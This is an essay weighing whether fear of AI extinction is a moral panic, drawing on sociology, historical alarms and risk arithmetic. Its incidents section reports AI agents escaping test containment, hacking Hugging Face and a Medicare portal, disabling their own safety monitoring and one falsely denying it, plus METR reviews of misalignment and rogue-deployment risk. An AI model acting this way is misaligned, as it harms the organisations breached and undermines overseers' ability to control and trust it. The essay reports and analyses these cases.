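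This correlation may arise because people already dislike AI in general and take particular dangers as reasons for that dislike. Alternatively, people may judge that companies are building AI carelessly and reasonably expect several bad results. Part of the correlation may also come from the questionnaire, since some people choose high numbers on any scale of concern. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations, but it does rule out a division between people who fear for their values and people who fear for their lives.

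Neither kind of threat ranked consistently above the other. People worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all of which already involve AI. Autonomous weapons came sixth, giving up more and more control to AI seventh, superintelligence thirteenth and relationships with AI fifteenth. The suffering of AI systems was last by a wide margin. More spiritual people were somewhat more worried about both superintelligence and AI relationships, with correlations of about 0.2. This slightly supports critics who see religious feeling in warnings of extinction, but correlations that small leave most of the variation in worry unexplained.

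Even a perfect measure of people's motives would not show whether their warnings were true. Suppose a woman dislikes AI because she believes only God should create minds, and she also says that an AI system could copy itself to another computer. Even if a psychologist could trace her alarm entirely to her faith, an engineer would have to test the system to find out whether it could copy itself.

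## Incidents and safety evaluations

Warnings of physical harm can be checked against events in a way that moral complaints cannot, and by late 2026 there had been enough incidents involving AI systems to begin checking. These incidents bear on three claims that people often treat as one: that AI systems sometimes act against instructions, that such acts can cause material damage, and that they could lead to extinction.

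### What the agents did

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* describes the best-known case, in which an agent left the environment meant to contain it during a security test in July, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) adds that the agent also got into a customer's account at a second company, Modal Labs, but not into Modal's core platform. OpenAI later said it had found nothing else as severe or as large, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

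In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". These judgements are compatible because the first is about damage, and an audit of the portal could confirm or correct it, while the second is about conduct. Small damage does not excuse a company for letting its software into a government's systems and then leaving the government unaware of it for about three months.

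Another episode did almost no damage. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a wiki for German software developers that had received some twenty edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and classed the episode as misalignment, meaning an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, according to Fortune (2026).

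On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the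 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Nobody can turn these cases into a general rate of misbehaviour. Companies choose what to publish, and OpenAI has pointed out that the industry has no agreed standard for reporting. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed. It then scanned 481 million and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is a misleadingly low rate, because the first stage of that scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and in most of the rest the model probably had no way to reach anyone. The institute's nine in 43 comes from tests of a model's hacking skills with the model's usual safeguards switched off, so it doesn't measure how often misbehaviour occurs in ordinary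 use.

There is strong evidence that AI systems sometimes act against instructions, even without a rate for how often they do so. The companies have admitted it, although several of the admissions embarrassed them, and outsiders found some of the cases first. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 24 incidents from public documents, even though it excludes tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. METR believes most of these incidents happened in real use, but many of the published accounts give little detail.

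"Against instructions" may not fit Anthropic's four incidents, because people had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A model that attacks a real company under that impression has done something nobody authorised, but it may have been following its instructions as far as it could tell. The agent that denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring is harder to excuse in this way.

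There is good evidence that such acts can cause modest material damage. A company that suffers a break-in has to investigate it, repair its systems and warn its customers, even if the intruder takes nothing of value. The known harm is to computers, data and people's time. None of the incidents above is known to have injured anyone, so they fall short of the danger to life and health described in warnings of extinction. Worse incidents are likely if companies connect more agents to critical systems, though this remains a prediction.

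### Careless companies

A more mundane reading of these incidents is that companies ran hacking tests, failed to contain them and then talked about "rogue" machines. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that this happened after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's security failures came to look like unpredictable quirks of its software. They think people should have judged the incident by existing rules on cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, has examined how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply when an AI system gains unauthorised access to data.

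Anthropic's incidents fit this reading well. All four happened in tests that one outside partner had built, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later backed away from the letter.

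The sceptics are right that whoever runs a hacking test is responsible for containing it, and that a company should not escape liability by describing its product as wilful. But a wrong setting explains only how a model could reach the internet, not why it broke into something once it was there. In the British test, the institute had enabled internet access on purpose, and Mythos 5 overstepped in nine runs but not in the other 34, so access alone cannot explain its behaviour.

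The companies have not consistently blamed their AI systems. Anthropic first blamed a setting, and OpenAI called the wiki episode misalignment only after journalists had exposed it. A company that hoped to profit from stories about powerful, wayward AI would have had little reason to hide that episode. This is some evidence against the theory that the industry promotes such alarm as advertising, at least when its own failures are involved.

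Human carelessness is also part of the danger people have warned about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists opportunity among the conditions for losing control, and a company creates that opportunity when it leaves a capable agent connected to the wrong network. Classifying an incident as an ordinary security failure therefore helps establish who should be liable and what to fix, but it does not show that the hazard is imaginary, since ordinary failures have caused many industrial disasters.

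### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Companies also publish their own assessments of the dangers of their systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had nevertheless raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

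METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

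The review was fairly light. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR's agreement with the report's conclusion still has some value, because METR had no evident wish to flatter the report. METR did not say that the risk was high or that Anthropic had shown its models to be safe.

METR calls the risk low because the models' capabilities are limited, which is a good reason but a weaker one each year as models improve. METR has relied on this reason before. METR (2025) gave it as one ground for thinking that sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to be a serious risk. In May 2026, METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, but accepted that the risk was very low because other evidence indicated that the model, Opus 4.6, could not do research and development in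 key domains.

By November METR was more concerned. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This matters for control because AI systems that speed up research would help produce stronger systems, perhaps before anyone knew how to supervise them.

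The limits of AI models' abilities are also getting harder to find. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. But Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success, and METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

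### How fast the limits are moving

METR measures AI progress by giving models tasks, mostly in software, and timing skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

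A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. At that pace, it would have nearly doubled between mid-July, when the models in Anthropic's report were current, and 20 October, when METR published its review. METR called the risk low because of what the models could not do, so that verdict has to be checked again for each new model. A verdict based on trust in Anthropic's safeguards might have carried over to a stronger model with the same safeguards.

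A long time horizon does not by itself mean that an AI system could escape control, though. The tasks used to measure it have answers that a computer can check, and much of what a system would need in a long conflict with people is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas a year earlier models were clearly below it.

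AI systems also do worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the length of tasks models can complete, based on METR's measure, with figures that OpenAI and Google released about tasks inside the companies. If a model has to succeed 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This is mildly reassuring, because one mistake could expose an agent trying to stay hidden for months. But thousands of copies of an agent can attempt break-ins, and a single success can do damage even if most attempts fail.

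A claim about a physical hazard may be checkable in principle, but the public gains little from that if the evidence is a trade secret. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

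### From a break-in to the end of humanity

The incidents are evidence for only some of the steps that, according to the warnings, lead to loss of control and extinction. They show that training can produce systems that act against their developers' wishes, and that some of these systems can gain access they were not supposed to have. Both points were more speculative when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in 2023. The incidents do not show that an AI system could resist people determined to stop it, let alone kill everyone.

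METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning one that runs without the company's knowledge or permission. According to the summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. None of the published incidents involved an agent that people could not shut down.

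The record therefore gives weak support to the claim that such acts could end in extinction. It makes some of the early steps more credible, but the later ones still rest on argument. Researchers' estimates of the probability add no evidence for those later steps, because they are judgements about the same argument. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that the science of loss-of-control risk is, to put it generously, "nascent", and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught their models to pass the tests.

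Sceptics can fairly say that, as far as anyone knows, people have regained control every time so far. That is evidence about the systems of 2026, but it is less reassuring because those systems are improving so quickly. The warnings would look weaker if agents became much more capable while their unauthorised acts grew rarer and milder, under monitoring that outsiders had tested. They would look much stronger if an agent kept itself running for weeks after its operators had tried to stop it, even if it had hurt nobody.

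## When calling an AI fear a moral panic answers it

Calling a fear a moral panic can be a good reply to someone who thinks other people's habits are ruining society. It is a much weaker reply to someone who thinks AI could kill them, unless it comes with evidence that AI won't. Critics of AI warnings sometimes give that evidence and sometimes use only the label.

### The charge in premises

The best-known version of the charge dates from 6 June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay of nearly 7,000 words on the website of his firm, a16z. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reported that he wanted people to stop "freaking out". His argument has four steps:

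1. Every important new technology, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic in which people convince each other that it will destroy the world or society.
2. A moral panic is irrational by nature. It may start from a legitimate concern, but it inflates the concern until serious problems become harder to deal with.
3. The present alarm about AI is a moral panic.
4. The people spreading it should therefore not decide what the law says about AI.

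The dispute is over the third step. To show that people have inflated the danger, Andreessen needs at least a rough estimate of how large it is. If he has one, he can state it directly, and calling the fear a panic adds little. Otherwise, he is assuming the exaggeration he was supposed to prove.

The history in the first step cannot fill this gap. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as a 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine. But a list of panics leaves out the warnings that were right, because nobody calls them panics any more. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, and it did. CSIS's own list includes a pundit's 2019 estimate of how many people the next pandemic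 would kill, and whatever was wrong with the number, a pandemic did begin that year.

Warnings of extinction are also a special case, because if one had been correct, nobody would be alive to read about it. The many failed predictions are still a good reason to doubt a new one at first, but not to dismiss an argument for it without examining it.

Andreessen granted that many technologies have had bad results, so a panic does not prove that there is nothing to worry about. He dismissed the fear of extinction on the grounds that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that because it is not alive, it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone, any more than a toaster can. This argument is about the hazard itself, so its strength does not depend on whether anyone has panicked. It is not very strong, because MIRI's argument needs only a system that steers towards an outcome,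 as a chess program does, and AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 without being alive.

Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another investment firm, complained that this was the only thing Andreessen said about the issue itself, and that he otherwise psychoanalysed his opponents. The complaint is slightly unfair, because he also asked what would falsify the warnings and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Those are good questions, and people who predict extinction should answer them.

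Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) make a more careful case in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They define a technopanic as an intense response to new media or technologies, and state that using the word does not mean the technology is harmless. They mainly argue that frightening language pushes politicians towards strict rules, which may prevent useful inventions, and that it crowds out calmer discussion. A person could accept all of this and still expect AI to cause human extinction, because a warning can have harmful effects and still be true.

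They also accuse their opponents of inflating the threat, which is a claim about its size. But the signs of a technopanic that they list do not measure size. They include quasi-religious language, allusions to *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and a failure to mention trade-offs. Ignoring trade-offs is a fault in an argument, but calling for sweeping controls is not, because people would also do that if the danger were as great as they say.

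ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (May 2023) used the charge of panic to advise policymakers to put off laws aimed at generative AI until the final stage of what it called the tech panic cycle. Waiting does little harm if the fear is baseless, but if the fear is correct, there may be no final stage. Techdirt's *2024* reported that the AI panic peaked and then fell that year, but AI models kept improving while it fell, so neither the rise nor the fall in alarm was a good guide to the technology.

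People still often call fear of AI a moral panic. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) dismisses predictions that the sky is falling and complains that they hold back important technology, though it is about the backlash against technology in general. In November 2026 Luccioni and LaCroix defined a moral panic as public outrage that far exceeds objective harms. For AI companions, they can cite research finding that people's early fears of isolation were often exaggerated. They have no comparable measurement for extinction, which they call hypothetical. But a harm that has not happened yet can still be large, as a nuclear war would be.

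### Nobody hurt, nobody doing wrong

Garland explains why people like to call a fear a moral panic and when doing so fails to answer the fear. The young sociologists who developed the idea of moral panic in the 1960s and 1970s often had more in common with drug takers and Mods than with the police. According to Garland, they told respectable society that the problem was smaller than people thought, because "no one here is getting hurt", and that people should be more tolerant, because "no one here is doing wrong".

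The two parts need different support. The first is a factual claim, which Cohen defended for Clacton with court records and repair bills. Evidence of that kind cannot establish the second, because it is a moral judgement. It rests on an argument for tolerance, perhaps that adults may dress as they like and that magistrates should not punish people for their haircuts.

An appeal to tolerance can be enough to answer a fear about the moral order. Suppose a man believes that people who fall in love with chatbots are undermining marriage. A critic can answer that other people's romances are not his concern. The man may reject this answer, but it addresses his claim. If he instead believes that chatbots are driving lonely teenagers to suicide, an appeal to tolerance doesn't address his claim, and the critic has to find out whether this is happening.

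Andreessen's essay also answers the two kinds of fear differently, though it doesn't mention the distinction. He replies to people who fear that AI will spread hate speech and misinformation by asking whose values AI is supposed to follow, and accuses them of imposing a "niche morality" on everyone else. This appeal to tolerance suits the complaint about offensive speech, but it works less well when misinformation persuades someone to take a dangerous medicine. He answers people who fear extinction by arguing that the machines will not kill anyone, since an appeal to tolerance would not address that fear.

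Andreessen raises a moral-order threat of his own. He writes that the greatest risk of AI is that China will come to dominate it, and he wants to ensure that "our way of life" survives. A critic could call this a moral panic with a foreign government as the folk devil. Andreessen would presumably reply that Chinese surveillance is real, and he would be right to want the critic to look at the evidence.

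Defending the people who build AI does not answer the fear of extinction either. Andreessen calls AI engineers heroes and denies that they are reckless, but engineers who mean well could still build a system that kills people, just as a careful driver with faulty brakes can kill a pedestrian.

### Four alarms

It would be a mistake to conclude that a fear deserves respect because it is about bodies. People have been terrified of physical dangers that did not exist, and they have also been right about threats to values. Four well-documented alarms show that all the combinations occur:

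| | The danger was real | The danger was slight or absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly a moral-order threat** | Watergate | Mods and Rockers |
| **Physical-harm threat** | London smog | Satanic ritual abuse |

Satanic ritual abuse is the most important example because the alleged physical harms were the most frightening and the hazard did not exist. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, some British social workers, therapists and police officers came to believe that secret groups of devil-worshippers were raping and killing children. In February 1991 officials took nine children from their homes in Orkney in dawn raids. A sheriff dismissed the case in April, and the children went home. The anthropologist Jean La Fontaine examined 84 alleged British cases for the government and reported in 1994 that three involved some kind of ritual, but she found no evidence of satanic abuse in any of them. Garland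 wrote in 2008 that some people were still in prison because of the panic.

The answer to this alarm was that the killings had not happened. A plea for tolerance would not have worked, since killing children is wrong under any moral code. The alleged harm was also so terrible that sceptics risked looking indifferent to abused children, which made the alarm harder to question. People who warn of extinction can gain the same unearned protection from questioning, because doubting them may look like not caring whether everyone dies.

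A fear can be mistaken even when experts share it. CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* compares fears that AI will help people develop biological weapons with the seventeenth-century fear of witchcraft, which many elites and experts shared. The comparison is a useful warning against relying on authority, but it fails as an argument about the hazard because germs, unlike spells, can kill people. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians and killed five people without any help from AI.

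Counting signatures has a similar weakness, since a long list of names shows that many people are worried, but not that they are all worried about dying. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe two researchers' interviews with early signatories of the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Most of those interviewed did not expect the apocalyptic outcome described in parts of the letter, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line".

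In December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London for five days. Officials counted about 4,000 extra deaths, and later researchers put the total nearer 12,000. Anyone who had called the alarm about the smog a panic would have been wrong, whatever they thought of the people raising it.

Watergate shows that a threat to values can be as real as a threat of physical harm. In 1972 men working for President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the offices of the Democratic Party. Nixon's press secretary dismissed it as "a third-rate burglary attempt", and he had a point in material terms, since nobody was injured and the burglars took little. But Nixon's own tapes later showed that he had tried to obstruct the investigation. The scandal damaged the rule that a president must obey the law. Saying that no one was hurt was true but did not answer the complaint, which was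 about wrongdoing that had in fact occurred.

The case of the Mods and Rockers is harder to classify than it looks. The disorder was minor and the gangs were imaginary, so the fear was largely baseless. But the way of life the magistrates were defending did fade. Long hair and contraceptive machines became ordinary, and people who cherished the old conventions lost something. The tolerant reply was that people were entitled to abandon those conventions, not that the conventions would last.

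These cases show what can happen, but not how often. They also show that knowing what a fear is about isn't enough to tell whether it is justified. Extinction from AI belongs in the bottom row of the table, but we can't tell from the warnings alone which column it belongs in.

### How much concern would be right?

Waddington complained that Hall and colleagues never said how much concern about mugging would have been right. Without such a standard, calling a concern "disproportionate" may mean only that a sociologist is less worried than the public. The writer Simon Watney went further, arguing that sociologists always compare a reaction with their own picture of reality rather than with reality itself.

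David, Rohloff and colleagues report in *The Idea of Moral Panic* that some critics have since given up the concept, and others have tried to remove the judgement from it. Goode defends the original version and thinks researchers can measure disproportion.

Goode is right about harms that people can count, and Waddington's objection is much weaker for them. Sharks kill roughly half a dozen people a year worldwide, and rabies kills tens of thousands. If a country where rabies was common spent more on protecting swimmers from sharks than on vaccinating dogs, its priorities would be out of proportion. Comparing the two dangers is enough to show this, even without knowing exactly how much fear each one warrants.

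One of the two numbers is missing for extinction from AI, which is the problem Ungar saw with all unsettled risks. But people can learn about a danger that has never occurred without waiting for an accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the world. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it would not, because the burning region would lose energy faster than it produced it.

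Bethe had a well-tested theory of how nuclei and radiation behave. Nobody has a comparable theory of what goals a neural network will acquire in training, or of what a system far more capable than people would do. So neither sceptics nor people certain of doom can yet settle the question for AI as Bethe did for the atmosphere. Andreessen objected to being told "You can't prove it won't happen!" He was right that this proves nothing, since people could say the same about witches. People who predict a catastrophe have to give reasons for expecting it, which their critics then have to answer.

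In *Risk Society*, Beck remarked of nuclear power that any probability of an accident is too large when a single accident means annihilation. On this view, nobody needs to know whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million, because both are unacceptable.

Beck's rule is persuasive when the alternative is safe, as it might be if a town could get the same electricity from a windmill. It gives no guidance when the alternative is dangerous too. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote a 2023 essay in which Yudkowsky wanted governments to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs. A nuclear war could also annihilate a great many people, so the rule would forbid both building superintelligence and enforcing a ban on it. Choosing between them would require estimating which was more likely to end in disaster, and the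 rule was meant to avoid such estimates of probability.

### Six hundred thousand expected deaths

A milder version of Beck's thought survives, and simple arithmetic shows what it can and cannot do. Suppose that AI has a 1 in 13,700 chance of killing everyone in the coming year. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

8,200,000,000 ÷ 13,700 ≈ 600,000.

The expected number of deaths, 600,000, is roughly the number of people malaria kills in a year. It is an average over a 1 in 13,700 chance that AI would kill everybody and a 13,699 in 13,700 chance that it would kill nobody, so it does not mean that anyone thinks 600,000 people will die.

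A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 13,700, or about 0.7% over a century, implies roughly as many expected deaths per year as malaria causes. Few people would call concern about malaria a moral panic, so someone who puts the risk of extinction that low can still take it very seriously without being hysterical. Calling extinction "very unlikely" is therefore not enough to prove that people are overreacting. A critic has to argue that the chance is extremely small, or that nothing useful can be done about it.

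But no evidence supports the figure of 1 in 13,700. It is the number that makes the expected deaths match the death toll from malaria. At 1 in 10, the same method gives 820 million expected deaths. At one in a million it gives 8,200, and at one in a billion about eight. The total isn't evidence of danger, because it is calculated from an assumed probability, and the multiplication doesn't test whether that probability is right.

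People who want AI to develop faster can use the method too. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 600,000 deaths, which would offset the hypothetical risk. Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation for reasons like this. His estimate of the benefit would need evidence as much as the estimate of the risk does.

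Equal totals do not justify equal spending either. Health workers know fairly well how many lives a bed net saves, but nobody knows how much a given law would reduce the chance of extinction. This was part of Calo's complaint about the word "priority". But some philosophers think extinction would be much worse than the sum of the deaths, because it would also prevent all future generations from living. Their view, too, does not change the probability of extinction.

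The calculation is most useful for finding out what two people disagree about. If one thinks the chance is 1 in 10 and the other thinks it is 1 in a billion, they disagree about the probability rather than differing in temperament. They have to settle the matter by comparing their reasons for those estimates, not by calling each other hysterical or complacent.

### Before and after a disaster

Sociologists do not apply the label "moral panic" to every reaction that fits it. Garland thinks they follow an unspoken ethics of attribution, a sense of when it would be tactless or cruel to call someone's alarm a panic. His main example is the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thinks it met all five of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria and had the moral dimension he also requires. Six months after the attacks, a journalist interviewed several experts on moral panics, including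 Goode and Philip Jenkins. They agreed that the reaction resembled a moral panic in most respects, but carefully declined to call it one.

Part of the reason was that nobody knew whether more attacks were coming, but Garland suspects that the main reason was respect for the dead and the bereaved. By 2008, when feelings had cooled, some writers had begun to describe the response as an enormous moral panic. The attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people, so the hazard was real. The case shows that people can also overreact to a real physical danger, for example by locking up men who had nothing to do with it.

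This restraint depends on there being victims, so it is an unreliable guide to danger. Nobody has died in an AI takeover, so calling the fear of one a panic doesn't seem heartless. If an AI system killed ten thousand people, few commentators would still call the fear a panic. But warnings given before the deaths would have been more useful, and people would have felt free to mock them.

Cohen came to worry about this kind of error. Long after the book on the Mods and Rockers he wrote *States of Denial*, about how governments and the public avoid facing atrocities. Garland describes denial as the other end of a scale that begins with moral panic. In a panic people react too much, and in denial they react too little. Cohen distinguished three forms:

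- Literal denial: nothing happened.
- Interpretive denial: something happened, but it was not what people think.
- Implicatory denial: it happened, but it was not really bad or was justified.

The official response to the London smog was something close to the second form. When death rates stayed high in the early months of 1953, the Ministry of Health blamed influenza, which later researchers found could explain only a small part of the excess. Harold Macmillan, the minister for housing and local government, treated the public health disaster as a craze, privately telling colleagues that smog had somehow captured the imagination of the press and the public. He suggested forming a committee, reasoning that the government could not do much but could look busy.

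People who warn about AI sometimes accuse their critics of denial, which has the same flaw as the moral panic charge. The accusation is correct only if the danger is real, so it cannot be used to show that the danger is real. When Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins resulted from a misconfiguration, this may have been interpretive denial or an honest but incomplete explanation. Deciding which it was requires looking at what the models did, and calling it "denial" adds little to that evidence.

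Sociologists disagree about whether a moral panic can ever be a good thing. According to David and colleagues, Critcher regards Cohen's idea of a good moral panic as a contradiction in terms. They add that some writers hesitate to apply the label to climate change or the 2008 banking crisis because they think the public has reacted too little. Garland notes that people in a moral panic almost never describe themselves as panicking. One exception is the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who wrote in a 2023 essay quoted by Weiss-Blatt and colleagues that "we need to panic about AI" because people cannot deal with a threat to the whole species without getting worked up. He may be right about that, but a public that has deliberately worked itself up will find it harder to notice if the threat turns out to be small.

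### What a motive can show

Philip Jenkins changed his mind about child pornography on the Internet, even though his training, politics and published work all gave him reasons to call the fear of it exaggerated. He had spent a decade arguing that various menaces were "vastly overblown", and Garland reports that he considered himself a libertarian who wanted to keep the criminal law out of personal morality.

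His reversal is a reminder to examine what people fear before deciding what is wrong with them. If he had instead studied the campaigners against online pornography, he would probably have found religious zeal, press sensationalism and politicians looking for votes. Those findings could all have been accurate without correcting his mistaken view of the pornography.

People often explain AI fears instead of answering them. *Why They Disagree (2025)*, a catalogue of opinions about AI risk, records one speaker who says talk of extinction reflects men's anxiety about losing status to cleverer machines, and two who trace the fear to fiction and culture. Andreessen says some AI scientists confess guilt to claim credit for something important, some safety experts are paid to be pessimistic, and others belong to what he calls an apocalypse cult.

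Such explanations need their own evidence, and they seldom have it. Garland reports the sociologist Paul Rock's criticism that analysts of moral panics often fail to show that the hidden anxieties they describe exist or caused the alarm. A researcher could test the theory about status by asking whether the people who care most about being clever are also the most afraid of AI. Even if they were, this would explain only why they noticed or imagined the danger. Finding out whether the danger is real would require examining the AI systems themselves.

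Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he writes that he is thrilled to back as many of their engineers as he can. If a salary from a safety charity disproved a warning, his investments would also disprove his reassurance, and readers would learn nothing about AI from either argument. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* takes a better approach. It attacks organisations that survey the public to find which messages will turn people against AI, but respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, while strongly disagreeing with them. It is fair to distrust a campaign that chooses its messages for their popularity, but those messages may still be true.

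Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word. Anyone can examine MIRI's six links, regardless of who wrote them or why. But nobody outside Anthropic can fully check its account of how much AI is speeding up its own research, because parts of METR's assessment are redacted. The company's interest in selling shares is therefore a good reason to give its word less weight. This makes the public less certain about the danger, but it is not evidence that there is none.
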